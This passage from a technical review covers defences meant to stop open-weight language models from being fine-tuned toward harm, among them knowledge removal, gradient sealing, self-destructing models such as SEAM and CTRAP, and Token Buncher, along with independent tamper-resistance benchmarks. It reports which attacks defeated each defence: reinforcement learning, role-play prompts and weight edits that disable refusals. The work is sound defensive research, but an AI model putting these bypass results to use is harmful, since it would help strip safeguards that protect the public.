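- On unlabelled text, they train normally.

After training, they set $\theta_R$ to zero. They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block. For any given level of general knowledge, the model with this part deleted was worse at biology than models trained with either of two data filters. The method also slowed learning overall, equivalent to losing about 5 to 6% of the training computation.

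Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the biology loss of an unfiltered one.

| Protection | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

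Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning the subject took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two thirds as much as the original training contained, which suggests that little of the knowledge remained. But 92 million tokens is only about 2.5% of the whole training set, because an attacker has to reteach only biology.

The method also worked well when labels were missing. In models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, the kept weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This leakage rate, under 1%, fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards. They were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, so the researchers judged them by loss.

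*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a network with a separate small module for each restricted subject, so a developer can switch subjects on or off for different users. One such model approximated five separate models trained on filtered data.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods all require training from scratch, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied gradient masking to three models that were already trained, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

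The researchers added eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that were more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. They then trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones. After training, they removed the new experts and used light unlearning to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

The original Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on hazardous biology and 82.4% on MMLU. The public version, without the added experts, scored 32.4% and 77.2%. Putting the experts back raised the scores to 80.8% and 80.1%. The added experts therefore held most of the hazardous knowledge. Removing them lowered the MMLU score by 2.9 points, and the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2.

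Biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of that decline across the three models. The separation was also less complete before the unlearning step. In Intern-S2, another of the models, removing the experts alone lowered the hazardous score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so much of the knowledge remained in the other weights.

Jin and colleagues report that the protection survives later fine-tuning. After the same fine-tuning on general instructions, Qwen3.5's hazardous score rose to 42.8% with their method and 78.3% with RMU. But they kept the extra experts in place during this fine-tuning, to absorb any hazardous learning, and removed them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model won't have those experts, so the comparison is useful to developers but doesn't measure tamper resistance.

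Wybitul and colleagues found that the same Wikipedia articles can yield a more or less entangled model. Together with the results above, this suggests that separability depends heavily on training. A developer can increase it with modest trade-offs. An attacker who controls later training could presumably do the same to a model whose developer had tried to make the two capabilities inseparable.

### Gradient sealing

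A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge but can still learn it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to obstruct the learning itself. Many units in a modern language model pass a number $u$, computed from the unit's input $h$, through a curve called SiLU:

$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is $c\,\phi'(u)\,h$, where $\phi'(u)$ is the slope of the curve and $c$ depends on the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about $-0.05$ at $u = -4$ and about $-0.001$ at $u = -9$. If forbidden text pushes $u$ far below zero, the gradient almost vanishes, so training on that text hardly changes the weights.

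To choose which units to seal, the researchers briefly train a copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and record the units in which $u$ rises. They then discard the copy and train the original to lower $u$ in those units on forbidden text while preserving its ordinary behaviour.

This can work only if a developer can predict where an attacker's data will make the model learn. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with facts about 20 fictional authors. They trained one copy of a 2-billion-parameter model on some of the facts and another on different facts about the same authors, then ranked the units in each copy by how much they changed. The rank correlation was 0.617, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. When they blocked learning in the tenth of each layer's units that they predicted would matter most, the model learned 24% less, a bigger reduction than from blocking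 random units. The prediction was therefore informative, but about three quarters of the learning still happened without those units.

The theory behind the method assumes that the directions in weight space that affect the forbidden ability can be split off from the others. Let $P$ project onto those sensitive directions, and let $g$ be the gradient from the attacker's data. For a small step of size $\eta$, the gain in forbidden ability is at most

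$$\eta\, K\, \|P g\| + O(\eta^2)$$

where $K$ limits how fast that ability can change. If sealing makes $Pg$ small, one step teaches little. The bound doesn't cover thousands of steps, during which the sensitive directions can turn. Nor does it show that a developer can seal them without harming benign abilities that use the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find directions belonging to safety alone is a reason for doubt, although they studied willingness and not knowledge.

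Sealing ranked first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons with other defences on the fictional authors, but its results are less impressive when compared with no defence at all. The scores below show how much of the forbidden answers an attacker could make the model reproduce while the model kept at least 90% of its original general ability, which is close to the joint success condition. The attacker and the defender used different facts about the same authors.

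| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 50.1% | 27.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 50.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 53.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 66.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 98.5% | 98.4% |

Sealing helped most in the two smallest Llama models. It made no real difference in the largest Qwen model, and the attacker did better against the sealed 8-billion-parameter Llama than against the unprotected one. The striking result for the 3-billion-parameter model calls for caution, because halfway through the attack that model had learned as much as its unprotected counterpart. Its score is low because its general ability had fallen below the 90% limit by then, and the defence was allowed to use up half of that margin before release. Each figure also comes from a single run.

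A sealed 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1% on hazardous biology after 125 steps of retraining, compared with 65.4% for an undefended model. RMU, which doesn't seal anything, did almost as well at 34.8%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models went through 10,000 steps of retraining, 80 times as many.

Measurements inside the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest why the protection is limited. Sealing reduced the average slope in the chosen units by 23% on the attacker's facts and by 11% on ordinary text. By the end of the attack, about 70% of the reduction on the attacker's facts had disappeared. Harmless training still worked, at least in economics, where three sealed models finished with almost the same loss as unprotected ones. A fairer test of whether sealing spares benign learning would use a subject close to the forbidden one, such as ordinary virology if the forbidden subject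 is weapons biology.

### Reasoning back to what was left out

Cloud and colleagues point out that filtering out weapons text might leave enough general biology for a model to work out the rest, while a broader filter could make the model useless for biology. They hope routing can balance these risks better, but accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

Researchers do not know how often models rebuild missing knowledge in this way. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter, and they cite evidence that language models can infer general facts from clues spread across their training text.

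A model that can plan experiments and work through a long chain of inference might recover a missing step that a weaker model could only have memorised. The filtering experiments could hardly have detected this. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training and answered single questions, and Rathi and Radford's were even smaller. Jin and colleagues' models are far more capable, but they were tested for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. To prevent a model from working out what was filtered, a developer would have to weaken its reasoning, which vaccine researchers also need.

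## Models built to break down when trained toward harm

Other researchers leave a model's abilities in place, including any dangerous knowledge, but train it so that a later attempt to make it harmful will wreck those abilities.

### Blocking a single task

Henderson and colleagues coined the term "self-destructing models", though their own models didn't break down as a whole. Their aim was to block one task. For that task, the released model should be no better a starting point than a network with random weights. Let $D_n$ be $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ any training procedure the attacker can afford to try, $M$ the resulting performance and $\theta_r$ a set of random weights. The advantage the attacker gets from the released model is

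$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

The block is complete if this is zero or less. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version for computation, which measures how much training the released model saves, but left testing it to later work.

The method has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker who trains the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attacker does worse, while keeping the loss on a useful task low. A model that always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly is as informative as one that always answers them correctly, because the attacker can flip the answers. The simulated attacker therefore gets to recalibrate the outputs before the outer loop measures the attacker's success.

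The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and professional biographies. The useful task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After the blocking, attackers who could try 50 training configurations did about as well as with a random network, however much data they had. Simulating 16 steps of an attacker's training was enough to stop attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps. An older method that simulated no steps had no effect.

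The model could still identify professions, but the defender had trained it to keep that ability, so the result is weak evidence about other benign tasks. A failed attack would also leave the attacker with a working profession classifier, which later methods are designed to prevent.

### SDD and irrelevant answers

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model is safe as long as it doesn't give harmful answers, even if it never refuses a harmful request. A model that can no longer answer anything meets that condition.

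Self-degraded defence pairs about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, one pair matches a request about cyberbullying with a short description of the author J. K. Rowling. A program compares the meaning of each request and its answer, and replaces any answer that is relevant. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs in the ordinary way.

The reasoning is that harmful training makes the harmful answer more likely than the model's original response. An ordinary safe model would have refused, and the attacker loses nothing useful by suppressing refusals. A model protected by SDD responds with well-written, informative text instead, so training against that response should make good writing less likely and reduce the model's general ability.

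SDD works only if training that makes the Rowling text less likely after a question about bullying also makes it less likely after a question about Rowling. The argument doesn't establish this, and it need not happen, because a language model's probabilities depend on the request. Chen and colleagues prove that harmful training can reduce general ability, but only in a simplified model of a network and under conditions, none of which concerns irrelevant answers.

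The experiments are more encouraging. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the largest of three small attacks raised the share of answers with the maximum harm score from 0.3% to 80% in the unprotected model, but the share stayed at zero in the protected model. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful training, not far above guessing, and rose to 49.1% after harmless training. But the comparison doesn't include an unprotected model's MMLU score after the same harmful training, so some of the 18-point drop may have come from the attack rather than the defence. The protection was also weaker in the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, where 18.1% of answers still got the maximum harm score, compared with 43.3% without SDD.

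A protected model answers dangerous questions with unrelated text even when nobody has attacked it. Chen and colleagues made a variant that first states that it refuses, and they report that it resisted attacks about as well as the original.

### CTRAP and collapse to one word

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) took two models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on harmful data. The unlearning slowed this attack at first but soon stopped making a difference. They argued that a model with strong general abilities can quickly relearn whatever a developer has removed. They concluded that a defence has to take away those general abilities, but only when someone trains the model toward harm.

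The chosen form of failure is that the model outputs the same word whatever the input. If $e$ is that word, such as "error", the collapse loss is

$$L_C(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(e \mid \text{preceding text})\big]$$

averaged over every position in a set of ordinary conversations. It is low when the model predicts $e$ everywhere, which would make the model useless. The developer therefore doesn't minimise it at the released weights but at the point where one harmful training step would lead:

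$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_C\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_H(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training. In the second, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the trap. Like Henderson and colleagues' method, this one simulates an attacker and adjusts the starting point in response, but it is designed so that the simulated attack ruins all of the model's language ability.

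In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the protected models gave harmful responses an average of 4.0% of the time after an attack, compared with 25.1% for unprotected models and about 18% for the best alternative defences. The largest attack on Google's Gemma 2 raised the share to 11.3%, compared with 65.5% without the defence. The protected models still learned harmless tasks well, and their average accuracy on sentiment, news classification and mathematics was at most one percentage point below that of the unprotected models. The safety training took 2.8 times as long.

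The evidence that these models collapse is weaker. One sample answer starts with three ordinary words and then repeats "error" dozens of times, but the main results measure only how harmful the answers are, not how much ability the model has left. Yi and colleagues also describe the collapse loss as rising during harmful training, but by their definition it should fall as the model collapses.

The tests also assume a fine-tuning service where the provider runs the training and the attacker only supplies data. Yi and colleagues kept this setting when they published the method at a language-processing conference in July 2026. An attacker who has downloaded the weights has many more options.

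### SEAM's three losses

Wang and colleagues designed SEAM for attackers who hold the weights. It acts directly on the gradients. With $g_H$ and $g_B$ again standing for the gradients of harmful and benign loss, the self-destructive loss is their cosine:

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_H \cdot g_B}{\|g_H\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

Training that lowers this number makes the two gradients oppose each other, so a plain gradient step toward harm also reduces general ability.

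If a model needs only a few steps to become harmful, those steps may not do enough damage. Wang and colleagues therefore add an unlearning loss, which rewards the model for doing badly on harmful answers:

$$L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) = -L_H(\theta)$$

Unlearning forces an attacker to train for more steps, and each extra step does more damage to the model. Unlimited unlearning would ruin the model before release, so in practice the training objective uses the logarithm of the unlearning term to limit its effect.

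The third term, $L_{\text{up}}$, is the model's loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote in reply to the same harmful requests. Wang and colleagues call it the utility preservation loss, although it contains no benign tasks. They found that it preserved general ability better than training on benign examples did. They suggest that it keeps the model's internal representation of harmful requests stable against the unlearning term. When they left it out, the model scored close to chance even before an attack.

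The full objective is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The training data were 4,000 harmful questions with answers from BeaverTails, a collection that covers 14 types of harm, and 4,000 ordinary instructions from a data set called Alpaca.

### Lowering the cosine without the Hessian

To lower the cosine by gradient descent, the developer needs the gradient of a quantity that is itself made of gradients. That brings in second derivatives. Write $\bar g_H$ and $\bar g_B$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ for their cosine. Then

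$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{\nabla^2 L_H\, \delta_H}{\|g_H\|} + \frac{\nabla^2 L_B\, \delta_B}{\|g_B\|}, \qquad \delta_H = \bar g_B - c\,\bar g_H, \quad \delta_B = \bar g_H - c\,\bar g_B$$

Here $\nabla^2 L_H$ and $\nabla^2 L_B$ are the Hessians of the two losses, and $\delta_H$ is the part of the benign direction perpendicular to the harmful gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute or store.

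Fortunately, the formula only needs each Hessian multiplied by one vector. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector, so the developer can estimate it by computing the gradient twice, the second time at slightly shifted weights:

$$\nabla^2 L_H\, \delta_H \approx \frac{g_H(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_H) - g_H(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $w^3$. The gradient is $3w^2$ and the second derivative is $6w$, which is 6 at $w = 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the developer can estimate the second derivative from just two gradients as $(3 \times 1.001^2 - 3)/0.001 = 6.003$, which is off by 0.003.

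Applying this to both losses gives SEAM's estimate, which takes four gradients:

$$\widehat{\nabla L_{\text{sd}}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_H(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_H) - g_H(\theta)}{\|g_H\|} + \frac{g_B(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_B) - g_B(\theta)}{\|g_B\|}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues prove that its error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_H}{\|g_H\|} + \frac{M_B}{\|g_B\|}\right) + O(\epsilon^2)$$

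where $M_H$ and $M_B$ limit how fast each Hessian changes near the current weights. In the one-weight example, the second derivative changes at a rate of 6, and $0.001/2 \times 6$ is the 0.003 found above.

A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces this error, but if $\epsilon$ is too small, the computer subtracts two nearly identical numbers and rounding errors dominate. The researchers used 0.001. Values of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the breakdown afterwards. The bound also loosens as the benign gradient gets shorter, and that gradient is usually short in a well-trained model. Most importantly, the bound only covers how accurately the developer computes a training step, not how the finished model will respond to an attacker.

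The coupling is the expensive part of the method. Training with it took about three times as long as training without it.

### Llama-2-7B under attack

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B. They measured general ability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores roughly 25%. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the model's answers to harmful requests. Before any attack, the protected model scored 50.8 for ability and the original scored 51.6. Both scored 5.0 for harmfulness.

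They then attacked both models at five levels of intensity, repeating each attack 20 times.

| Attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

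The unprotected model became very harmful and lost almost no ability. The protected model stayed harmless under the weaker attacks but lost some ability. After the two strongest attacks, it did no better than guessing, and its answers were strings of common words such as "the", "to" and "you". GPT-4o, used as a second judge, never gave the protected model an average score above 2.

To find out what the coupling contributes, Wang and colleagues cut its weight $\beta$ to a hundredth of the usual value. Under the second attack, harmfulness was still only 3.3, so the unlearning and refusal terms must have provided most of the resistance to that attack. Under the fourth attack, harmfulness was 67.5 and ability 47.3, close to the result for an unprotected model, compared with 0.2 and 25.8 at the usual weight. This is good evidence that the coupling causes the breakdown and that a developer can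 train such a link into a language model. Raising the weight doesn't seem to help, since a tenth of the usual value worked as well as a hundred times that value.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a broken model. They trained it on harmless data, harmful data and a mixture of the two, using 50 times as much computation as the attack. Its ability score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8. They suggest that a full repair might take as much computation as training from scratch.

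Permanent damage is a limited deterrent for an open-weight model, because the attacker can delete the broken copy, return to the original download and try something else, having lost only the cost of one run. It would be a stronger deterrent if the attacker had to pay for each new copy. An attacker who can make copies freely needs only one attempt to succeed.

Ordinary users could still train the protected model. After fine-tuning on medical exam questions, it scored 51.8%, compared with 51.2% for the original. The scores were 53.5% and 52.8% in law and politics, and 43.3% and 44.7% in mathematics and logic. The medical questions covered subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and psychology, but not virology, so they don't show whether a vaccine laboratory could train a model built to break down when trained toward weapons biology. A closer test used requests that sound dangerous but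 aren't. Training on 2,000 of these left the protected model's ability intact and cut the share of safe requests it wrongly refused from 16% to 8%.

### Results that cross the line

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30, which is a version of the joint success condition. None of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B met both thresholds, but three results elsewhere in the paper did.

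| Protected model | Harmfulness | Ability | Unprotected model, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 17.5 | 40.4 | 77.4 and 50.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 and 61.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, unseen types of harm | 11.7 | 49.7 | 27.1 and 51.9 |

In all three cases the protected model was far less harmful than the unprotected one. The two Llama-3 models had also lost much of their ability, so an attacker might not want them. If an attack succeeds only when the model loses at most 10% of its original ability, as in Hossain and colleagues' tests, neither attack on the Llama-3 models would count as successful.

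In the third case, which is more worrying for a defender, Wang and colleagues built the defence using seven of the 14 types of harm and attacked with the other seven. The weakest attack made the model somewhat more harmful, enough to cross the threshold, and lowered its ability by only about one point. Stronger attacks did break the model, with harmfulness falling to 1.5 or less, so the defence did carry over to harms the developer hadn't anticipated.

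The exact harmfulness limit also matters, because at least eight other results with harmfulness between 9 and 10 and ability above 39 would count as compromised if the limit were 9. A harmfulness score of 10 is hard to interpret, since it could mean that a tenth of the answers were clearly harmful or that the classifier rated all of them slightly harmful. The low ability threshold has the opposite effect, because it lets a model that scores 31 count as compromised even though it has almost nothing left to offer an attacker.

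The defence reduced the ability of some models more than that of Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, it lowered Llama-3 8B's score from 61.5 to 55.2, a loss of about 10%, which is as much as the stricter rule would allow an attacker to lose. Llama-3 3B lost 3.8 points, and two Qwen models lost 0.8 and 2.6 points.

### Attackers who respond to the coupling

Wang and colleagues then tested attackers who adapted to the defence. The most relevant one aimed to preserve benign performance as well as cause harm, which is the joint success condition. Harmfulness reached 9.4 and ability 44.6, compared with 65.7 and 52.9 for an unprotected model. Several other attacks, including slower and longer training and an attempt to undo the coupling, either left harmfulness under 10 or broke the model.

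In another test, the researchers hid harmful examples among harmless ones. At the highest proportion of harmful examples they tried, the protected model scored 9.5 for harmfulness and the unprotected one scored 76.6. They describe a gradual loss of ability as the proportion rose, but the ability scores they report hardly change, from 50.9 before the attack to 50.8 after the worst case. The model resisted this attack without breaking down, so the unlearning and refusal terms probably contributed more to its resistance than the coupling did.

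These tests used a limited amount of training, so they can't show whether an obstacle is permanent or only a long delay. According to the joint-rate derivation, opposed gradients slow an attacker who wants both capabilities, but stop the attacker only if the gradients are exactly opposed. Wang and colleagues leave to future work attacks that target specific harmful tasks while preserving the model's capabilities.

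Wang and colleagues support their explanation of SEAM with plots of the gradients from individual parts of the network, in which the angle between harmful and benign gradients is consistently above 90 degrees. This doesn't establish how close the gradients are to being exactly opposite. Angles of 100 and 179 degrees would both fit, but harmful training would damage the model by very different amounts in the two cases. Each plot also reduces gradients with millions of coordinates to two dimensions, and leaves out the dimension along which they vary most.

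SEAM did not stop one attack, which edits the weights directly to disable refusals. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on the protected model and 99% of the time on the original. SEAM's coupling damages the model only when someone follows the gradient from training on harmful answers, and this attack involves no such training. When the researchers trained the protected model further on more varied refusals, the attack's success rate fell to 36%.

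The paper doesn't report how much general ability the edited model kept, so the result doesn't quite prove that the attack met the joint success condition. It does suggest that the knowledge needed for harmful answers was still in the weights after SEAM's unlearning, and that the defence had mostly protected the model's tendency to refuse. The attack reached that knowledge without the harmful training that makes a SEAM model break down.

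### Token Buncher and reinforcement learning

SDD, CTRAP and SEAM are all designed to resist an attacker who trains the model on examples of harmful answers. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning instead needs only harmful questions and a program that scores the model's own attempts. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two attacks using the same hardware and similar training times.

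Reinforcement learning came closer to meeting the joint success condition. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the share of harmful answers to the StrongREJECT questions from 6% to 79%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 89%. Training on example answers produced at most 68% harmful answers, and the version that reached 68% cut GSM8K accuracy to 49%. The earlier defences, SEAM and CTRAP, offered little protection against reinforcement learning. Across three models and four reinforcement learning methods, the share of harmful answers was 57 to 81% with SEAM, 56 to 86% with CTRAP, and 68 to 86% with no defence.

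Feng and colleagues also found much larger side effects from SEAM than Wang and colleagues had. Before any attack, SEAM reduced the same Qwen model's mathematics accuracy from 89% to 36% and the share of safe requests it answered from 98% to 60%. Feng and colleagues used SEAM's default settings, whereas Wang and colleagues had tuned the settings for each model and measured ability with multiple-choice tests. The loss may therefore reflect poor tuning, but it also suggests that multiple-choice tests can miss worse performance on tasks that require written reasoning.

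Their own defence, Token Buncher, targets the variety that reinforcement learning depends on. The method generates several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If every answer is the same refusal, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Entropy measures this variety. For the next token $y$, it is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Feng and colleagues prove that the length of the reinforcement learning gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the model's entropy averaged over its answers. Entropy is 0.69 when a model chooses evenly between two tokens and about 0.008 when it chooses one of them 99.9% of the time. Because of the square root, the limit on the gradient falls only about ninefold between these two cases, so the protection is weaker than the drop in entropy suggests.

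Training the 7-billion-parameter model to have low entropy on harmful requests wasn't enough by itself. An attack still produced harmful answers to 42% of the StrongREJECT questions. The low entropy didn't carry over to all of the attacker's requests. Also, although refusal had become by far the most likely response, the less likely tokens kept their relative order, so a coherent harmful answer could take over as soon as the refusal weakened.

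Token Buncher addresses the first problem by using reinforcement learning for the defence as well. It rewards the model for low entropy on harmful requests and for staying close to its original behaviour on benign ones. For the second problem, the researchers train the model toward a target distribution with added noise. If $y^*$ is the next token of the safe response, the target is

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda & \text{if } y = y^* \\ \lambda z_y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

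where $\lambda = 0.01$ and the $z_y$ are random numbers that add up to 1. Normally the model almost always picks the safe token, so the noise is invisible. When an attack moves probability away from that token, it goes to random ones and the model produces gibberish. What fails is the ability to write coherently in reply to a harmful request, which is narrower than the general collapse that SEAM aims for.

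In the same tests across three models and four methods, protected models gave harmful answers to less than 2% of the StrongREJECT questions. Feng and colleagues also rewrote each WMDP question to include a malicious purpose. After an attack, protected models answered 3 to 11% of these questions correctly, compared with 41 to 65% for unprotected models. Guessing would score about 25%, so the protected models were evidently refusing or producing nonsense. The result therefore doesn't show that they had lost the knowledge. Before an attack, the defence changed mathematics and MMLU-Pro scores by less than three percentage points.

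The defence held when attackers trained for longer or tried to restore the missing variety. It was weaker against harmful requests set in fictional scenarios or role-play, which raised the share of harmful answers to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the developer's training data brought the share back below 1%, but the developer has to predict which kinds of request an attacker will use.

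Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the model on example answers and then used reinforcement learning. With Token Buncher alone, the model got worse at mathematics as it became more harmful. When they added SEAM's self-destructive loss, even a little training on harmful examples substantially reduced its mathematical ability. Making this model as harmful as an unprotected one damaged that ability severely, though Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who accepts this damage can still get answers with a harmful tone.

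## How these models fared in tests by others

The developers of SEAM, SDD and CTRAP tested their own defences against attacks they had chosen. Casper and colleagues note that research on such defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result they know of from tests by separate teams is resistance to several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because each step usually uses several examples (400 steps of eight examples each use 3,200), but the separate tests consistently find less resistance. Casper and colleagues add that models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

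Few developers run such tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning. Two evaluation frameworks from 2026 are meant to make such testing routine.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful examples in some form, two train it on harmless text, and one alters its internal signals while it runs. For each model and each kind of training, an automated search tried 40 versions of the attack. The researchers then picked the version with the highest StrongREJECT score within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy, so a defence that stops one version can still do poorly if another succeeds.

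In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Even training on harmless text made the models more harmful.

Five of the 21 were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, did best. Its worst score was 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model and about 10% for guessing. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but regrading to allow for this raised the score only to 24%.

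The 10% limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attacker on TAR only had to preserve most of an ability that was already poor. Compared with the original Llama, the tampered TAR models would probably count as too damaged to be useful. That would stop an attacker from meeting both conditions for success at once, but it also means that everyone who downloads the model gets a weaker one.

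Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9%, and the models still became harmful. Ordinary training on the same data as CTRL did just as much damage, so CTRL's method may not be the cause. Four other defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These four included SDD, the only self-destructive defence in the benchmark.

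The SDD result bears most directly on coupling. The researchers had to train the defence more strongly than its developers specified before it had much effect. When they then repeated some of the small attacks from the original paper, the protected model resisted the smallest, and larger ones reduced its general ability, roughly as SDD's developers had reported. But in the wider search, other attacks made SDD models about as harmful as undefended ones with at most a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro. So the link between harm and breakdown held for some kinds of training but not others. One would expect this if the harmful and benign gradients aren't exactly opposed, because some small step then improves both.

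### Failing at step 50 or at step 400

TamperBench scores a model by its state when an attack ends. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure that state at regular intervals during the attack. Suppose two protected models are equally dangerous after 500 steps of harmful training, but one model's protection failed at step 50 and the other's at step 400. Testing only before and after the attack would give them the same score, although the second model withstood eight times as much training.

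Let $a(t)$ be the model's accuracy on hazardous-biology questions after $t$ steps, and $b(t)$ its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral over $T$ steps is

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \big(1 - a(t)\big)\, b(t)\, dt$$

The published formula leaves out the division by $T$, but the reported scores appear to include it. If general accuracy stays at 0.6 in both models and hazardous accuracy jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 when the safeguard fails, the product is 0.42 before the failure and 0.18 after it. The model that fails at step 400 then scores 0.37, and the one that fails at step 50 scores 0.20.

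In the terms used earlier, the first model could be inseparable within a budget of 300 steps, but the second could not. For an attacker with plenty of data, the difference may be a few dollars. It matters more if good training examples are scarce, or if a well-meaning user trains the model briefly and stops. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured only every 100 steps, so they would not have noticed a failure at step 50 until step 100.

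The tests covered eleven models, three of them Llama models with added defences. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special protection, scored highest at 0.358. The best of the three defences, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama of the same size but a slightly later version scored 0.316. That 0.005 difference is too small to count as evidence that the defence helped, because each test had only 100 questions and changing one training setting moved the undefended score by 0.022.

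TAR came last, at about 0.15. Its general accuracy was 14%, and its average accuracy on hazardous biology was about 8%, far below the 25% that a model without that knowledge would get by guessing. The TAR model was probably failing to answer in the required form, as it often did in TamperBench, so its low accuracy is poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

The integral is also a poor measure for models designed to break down under harmful training. If that training reduces such a model to guessing on every test, the product is about $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$. This is almost the same as the 0.18 for a model whose capabilities the attacker has fully recovered, even though the defence worked as intended in the first case. To judge coupling, a tester would have to look at the two curves separately and check whether hazardous accuracy and general accuracy are ever high at the same time.

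### Defenders' tests and outsiders' tests

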